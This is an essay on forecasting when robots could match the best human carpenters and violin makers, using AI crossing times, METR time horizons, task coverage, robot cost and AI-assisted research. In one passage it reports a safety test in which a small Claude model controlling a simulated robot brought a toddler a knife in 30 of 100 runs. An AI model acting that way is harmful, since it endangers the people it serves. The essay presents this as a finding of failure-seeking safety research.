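AI researchers most often named their own kind of work, and neither construction nor manufacturing made the top five. This suggests that people see the difficulties in jobs they know and overlook them in other jobs. Yet the best AI systems had already overtaken nearly all competitive programmers by 2025.

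People close to a craft can also expect machines to take over sooner than they do, as the Carrara sculptor probably did when he predicted that machines would take over all the carving within three or four years.

The laundry forecast gives a rough idea of how far off the wiring date could be. Researchers expected laundry to take 5.6 years, but the wait has already passed ten years, at least 1.8 times the forecast. If the 17-year forecast for wiring is too short by the same factor, the date would move from 2040 to about 2054. But one task isn't enough to correct forecasts for all manual work, and the wait for LEGO so far is only about 1.2 times the forecast.

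## Extrapolating the trends to physical craftsmanship

Forecasts of household robots were too optimistic long before AI Impacts ran its first survey. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020.

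In chess, extending a straight line through past ratings predicted when AI would match the best humans more accurately than most experts did. Nobody has rated robots at carpentry or violin making, so a forecaster has to use other trends. The four obvious candidates are the time AI took to cross the human range in other skills, the growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, the rate at which robots take on new physical work, and the fall in the price of robots. All the dates below are calculated from the end of 2026.

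### Crossing times

AI Impacts (2020) published crossing times for several skills. Six of them, with the dates where it gives them, are:

| Skill | Range covered | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
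| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below expert to expert | – | – | about 10 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | untrained to trained person | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The figure for draughts could be as low as 33 years, because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program only to between about 1956 and 1961. The end date also reflects a lenient standard for matching the best human players, since Chinook took the title in 1994 after Tinsley fell ill.

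The estimate that AI took three years to cross the human range in classifying photographs rests on tests of very few people. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows and scores if one is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five of its staff and friends tried this and had a median error rate of 19%. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. For the top of the range, AI Impacts used the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had studied many of the categories. A program reached 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows what error rate a world-class human would achieve.

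AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that automated systems for detecting this disease, which damages the back of the eye, started just below expert level but still took about ten years to reach it. That finding may overstate how well most systems perform. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs detected 51% to 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

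The six figures range from 3 to 49 years. The four games, which took 20 to 49 years, are the better comparison for a craft because they cover most or all of the human range.

The AI programs in the table that started later also took less time. Those that started in the 1950s took about 40 or 50 years, the one that started in 1998 took 20, and the one that started in 2012 took 3. Some of this speedup may be real, but the table would look similar even if AI were no faster, because AI Impacts compiled it in 2020 and could list only finished crossings. A skill that AI entered in 2012 could appear only if the crossing took eight years or less.

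Handwork is one of the unfinished cases missing from the trend data. Researchers first tried to give machines humanlike dexterity before 1972, and more than fifty years later no robot has shown a beginner's skill in carpentry. Machines went from the first attempt to beginner level in almost no time in chess, in less than ten years in draughts, and in more than 14 years in sorting photographs.

*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* recounts how its author had been convinced by an argument that AI would rush through the whole human range, until Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed to the fifty years that chess took. Both views fit some of the evidence, because the speed depends on which part of the range one looks at. For a craft, the forecast therefore depends mostly on where robots stand now:

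| Level of robots in the craft at the end of 2026 | Comparison | Further years | Date of matching the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below beginner | the four games | 20 to 49, plus an unknown wait | after 2046 |
| Beginner | the four games | 20 to 49 | 2046 to 2075 |
| Beginner | sorting photographs | 3 | 2029 |
| Just beaten a professional | Go and chess | about 1 to 9 | 2027 to 2035 |

Based on the published tests, carpentry and violin making belong in the top row. If these crafts resemble the games, this method gives an earliest date of 2046 but no latest date. Its main weakness is that none of the crossing times helps estimate how long a robot will take to become a competent beginner.

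### Time horizons

A time horizon doesn't require anybody to define a beginner. METR estimates it by comparing an AI system's success rate with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. In its model, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the system's 50% horizon and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. (For multiple-choice tests, METR also allows for lucky guesses.) If t equals h, the exponent is 0 and p is one half. METR's usual value for β is about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.8, each time the task doubles in length. A system with a one-hour horizon would have a 65% chance at a half-hour task and a 35% chance at a two-hour one.

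In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the model to other kinds of task. Horizons in programming, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months (about four months for METR's own software tasks). Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area where growth was clearly slowing.

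The computer-use result is relevant to handwork because the models failed partly through imprecise control. In a sample of 550 failures on one test, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. But horizons were also short on a test that let models read the page's underlying code, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation.

Self-driving is the closest of these tasks to a craft, because the car has to act in the real world. METR measured it differently, using drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car fails at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, its chance of driving for t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t is about 0.69k, so a car that needs help every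 100 minutes on average has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

The 20-month figure is therefore a rough trend in the time between failures. Drivers may switch the software on only when the road looks easy, and METR thinks Tesla is probably far behind its rival Waymo, for which METR lacked the necessary data. METR also gathered results on RLBench, a set of robot tasks, but its findings don't include a doubling time for robots.

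Software horizons have since grown beyond the range that METR's tests can reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A rise from GPT-5's level to 16 hours over those nine months would be 2.8 doublings, or one about every three months. The four-month pace in the comparison was therefore sustained, at least for software.

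The next table shows how a forecaster could apply these rates to a craft. It is only an illustration. It assumes that robots can now complete half of the jobs that take a skilled maker five minutes, and asks when they could complete half of the pieces that take 200 hours. The second is 2,400 times as long as the first, and log₂ 2,400 is about 11.2, so the horizon has to double 11.2 times:

| Doubling time | From 5 minutes | From 30 seconds | From 5 minutes, with 99% success |
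|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.7 years | 4.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 7 months | 6.6 years | 8.5 years | 11.0 years |
| 20 months | 18.7 years | 24.3 years | 31.5 years |

The seven-month row uses METR's original estimate for software from 2019 to early 2025. Starting from 30 seconds instead of five minutes adds 3.3 doublings, which take about a year at the fastest rate and five and a half years at the slowest. The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and nobody has measured either for a craft.

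The PhAIL tests allow a very rough check on the starting point. The best model needed help every four minutes, and in that time it moved about four items, which a person can move by hand in under 12 seconds. Multiplying by 0.69 gives a horizon of about 8 seconds of human work. Reaching 200 hours from there would take 16.5 doublings, or 5 to 27 years. But the model was already old when tested, so newer robots probably start from a longer horizon.

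The last column of the table uses a 99% success rate because a maker who spoils half of their violins isn't a master. With β at 0.6, a robot that finishes 99% of its 200-hour pieces needs a 50% horizon about 200 times as long, or 40,000 hours, which requires another 7.7 doublings. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks and very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. The success rate measures only how often the robot meets the standard, so if the standard is a playable violin, a robot could meet it every time without making violins nearly as good as those of the best makers.

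Horizons also depend on how much help the system gets. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports on Anthropic's analysis of two million exchanges with Claude from November 2025. When software sent Claude tasks, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for work that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chats, where people could correct Claude along the way, Anthropic estimated that the rate fell to 50% at about 19 hours. A robot would probably also score better with a joiner there to correct it than working alone.

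The method's main weakness is that human working time may be a poor guide to difficulty in a craft. METR found this problem with questions about videos, where models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, and with freelance programming jobs ranked by price. A carver may spend a whole day on a plain background that a machine could do easily, then make the hardest cut of the piece in five seconds. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Likewise, making fifty identical chair legs is fifty short tasks, while making a violin is more like one long task because the maker has to fit each part to the ones already finished.

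METR's software tasks have clear rules for success that a computer can check. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Expert makers judge violins as a whole too, so the four-month rate is probably too optimistic for crafts, even if robots learn quickly.

### Task coverage

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) looks at robots directly. It estimates how much American work today's robots can do, across about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours. Robots can do about three-quarters of these, or 34% of all hours, but mostly in limited settings. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the breakdown:

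| What robots can do | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful yet | 26.3% |
| The task, but only in a place built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| The task in an orderly workplace, such as a warehouse, or somewhere unpredictable, such as a street | 23.9% |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. Taxi drivers top the list of exposed occupations, and most of the other occupations near the top also involve driving. The work most like a craft is the least exposed. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that many mechanics' and general repair jobs remain hard to automate because they need dexterity and the ability to handle the unexpected.

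Anthropic also estimates that, in an average year, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach. If U is the share of physical tasks still out of reach after n years, then

U = 26.3% × 0.98^n

0.98^n falls to about one half after 34 years, so U would be about 13% in 2061. U would take 114 years to fall to a tenth of its present value. If this trend holds and violin making is typical of the work that robots can't do yet, the first robot able to do it would arrive in about 2061. If violin making is in the hardest tenth of that work, the date would be after 2140.

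Running the same formula backwards is a useful check. Fifty years ago, 26.3%/0.98^50, or 72% of physical tasks, would have been out of reach, so robots could have done 28% of today's physical work in 1976. That seems high for machines that mostly repeated stored movements. Either the study overestimates what robots can do in a purpose-built setting, or progress has been faster than 2% a year in some periods and slower in others.

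The ratings are also uncertain because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help make them. Claude can rate 19,000 tasks quickly and by a single standard, while testing them with real robots would take years. But it has learned about robots largely from what people have written, including companies' claims about their own products. Performance on text descriptions can also differ from physical performance. Claude models nearly always responded safely when Bhamidipaty and colleagues described household situations to them in words, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiment tested safety and was designed to find failures, but ratings based on descriptions could be wrong for similar reasons.

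The bigger problem for forecasting top human performance is that coverage measures only whether a robot can do a job at all. A computer-controlled router would presumably count as carving in a purpose-built setting, so robots could cover all of woodworking and still be worse than the best carvers at handling an unfamiliar board.

### Cost

Anthropic finds that robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few jobs where they can. According to El Español, a robot costs $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a worker. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs 3.8 to almost 6 times as much as a person.

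Welding shows why the gap is so large. Factories have used robots to weld for decades, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the results, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Automating all of this work costs about five times as much as a human welder.

If robot prices keep falling by 3% a year, as they have in the past, Anthropic expects the competitive share to reach 10% in 40 years, when prices would be about 30% of what they are now. In a job where robots now cost five times as much as people, they would take 53 years, until about 2080, to match people on cost if wages stayed the same. Small price cuts make little difference because few jobs are close to the point where robots and people cost the same. A 20% fall in prices would raise the competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

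The 3% figure comes from the past cost of equipment, but humanoids are a new product and could get cheaper much faster. If their prices fell by 20% a year, they would drop by 70% in five and a half years instead of 40 years. The cost of a robot's work also depends on its speed. If the Chinese humanoid priced at about $50,000 lasts five years, it costs $10,000 a year, far less than a packer's wages. But if it works at a quarter of human speed, the owner needs four of them to do one person's work in the same hours, which comes to $40,000 a year before repairs and supervision. Doubling the robot's speed would save as much as halving its price, so a forecast should account for both.

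None of this gives a date for matching the best craftsmen. The first machine to match them could be an expensive experiment that never makes a profit. In chess, Deep Blue was a specially built supercomputer, and it beat Kasparov about nine years before ordinary programs passed the highest human rating.

The best makers may even be easier to compete with on cost than lower-paid workers. A maker who charges $30,000 for an instrument that takes 200 hours earns $150 an hour, while a packer who earns $49,000 for 2,000 hours makes about $24.50 an hour. A robot that matched the maker's quality and speed could therefore cost about six times the packer's hourly wage to run and still break even.

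There are few such makers to compete with. If the robot cost $50 million to develop and made 5,000 instruments, each would have to bring in $10,000 just to cover development. A company deciding what to automate next would find far more customers in warehouses. Cost therefore affects the date indirectly, by making anyone less likely to try.

### Why the methods disagree

The four methods give very different dates, mostly because they are dates for different events:

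| Method | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing times | robots match the best humans, if they are already beginners and progress as in the games | 2046 to 2075 |
| Time horizons | robots complete half of 200-hour pieces, from an assumed start of 5 minutes | 2030 to 2045 |
| Task coverage | robots can do half of the physical work now out of reach | about 2061 |
| Cost | robots are cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks | about 2066 |

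Only the crossing times refer to the best humans, and they depend on an assumption that current robots don't meet. The other forecasts could all come true, in almost any order, without a robot ever making an outstanding chair.

Time horizons and task coverage are harder to reconcile, because both are meant to measure what machines can do. A horizon that doubles every 20 months would double more than 20 times, growing about 1.5-million-fold, in the 34 years that robots need to take over half of the remaining physical work. A robot that began with five-minute jobs would then have a horizon of some 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, but would still be unable to do half of the physical tasks that robots cannot do today.

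Therefore, either at least one of the trends must be wrong for this kind of work, or the length of a task isn't what makes it hard. The second is quite plausible for some jobs. A mechanic may need only a minute to undo a bolt behind an engine, but has to reach it, feel for it and turn it without seeing it. A robot with the wrong kind of hand will fail at this, however good it becomes at long tasks.

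The 2% trend could also be out of date. It covers decades when engineers programmed most robots for one task at a time, and robot foundation models might break it, as AlphaGo broke the trend in Go. Repeating Anthropic's study in three years would be a simple test. If the old trend holds, the share of physical tasks out of reach will fall from 26.3% to about 24.8%. A fall to 15% would be strong evidence of a faster pace, provided the same version of Claude rated both sets of robots, since a newer version might rate robots' abilities more optimistically.

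The fast software trend is also open to doubt. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks, and that researchers may choose subjects where they expect progress soon. Handwork is expensive to practise and hard to score, so the 20-month rate for self-driving seems a better guide. Even that may be too fast, because Tesla can learn from many customers' cars, and no company has nearly as many robots in woodworking shops.

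### Could AI speed up robotics research?

These trends come mainly from periods when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a large part of it, robots could improve faster than any of the trends suggest.

An experiment at Anthropic gives an idea of how large the effect could be on programming. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other couldn't. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human assistance. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first request and approved commands. OKDIARIO's *La ciencia asegura que la IA se acerca demasiado rápido* gives the times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

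| Who did the tasks | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Claude was about 19 times as fast as the better team. Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 working alone had got stuck connecting to the robot dog. But the teams were beginners, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude is 19 times as fast as a professional roboticist. The tasks were also limited to things like connecting the camera and writing a program to steer the dog.

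Claude failed at the part that needed physical control. It could get the dog behind the ball but couldn't make it push the ball accurately back to the start, which requires repeatedly watching the ball and correcting the movement. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this. Anthropic adds that none of the tasks involved the harder low-level work of robot control, such as developing the rules that drive the motors.

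A standard formula shows how much faster programming would help. If AI speeds up a share s of the research by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 20, close to the result for the robot dog, the effect on three of the earlier figures would be:

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Go's 30-year crossing | 18.7 years of horizon growth | 34 years to halve the work out of reach |
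|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 23 years | 14 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 16 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 4 years | 3 years | 5 years |

The share of the research that AI does matters much more than its speed, because even if AI did half of the research instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. The table also oversimplifies by treating the gain as a single step, since AI may keep getting better at research. If each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 20 months, the 11.2 doublings would take about 12 years instead of 18.7.

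Faster research would not affect all of the trends equally. Chess programs improved largely because computers got faster, so faster research on the programs alone would have shortened that crossing by less than the formula implies. AI companies use their own models to write code, so the recent software horizons may already reflect some help from AI. In that case, shortening the four-month doubling time again would count that help twice.

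Prices may change least, because AI research assistants don't make steel or copper cheaper. But the assistants could make robots cheaper to set up. The chair-building robot took engineers three years. If a model could do most of that work in a week, many small workshops could afford a robot that now makes sense only for a car factory. This could matter more to a craft than a cheaper robot arm, since small workshops rarely make enough of any one thing to justify years of programming.

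For the best handwork, testing is probably the hardest part to speed up. Suppose a team needs 20 rounds to improve its robot, and in each round the robot makes an instrument for experts to judge. If each instrument takes 200 hours at human speed, a robot working at that speed would need 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months nonstop, even if AI analysed each result immediately. At a fifth of human speed, it would need more than two years. A hundred robots could make a hundred instruments in each round, but they couldn't start the second round until the first had finished. Simulation could replace some of the rounds if it could accurately predict how the wood would split and how the finished instrument would sound.
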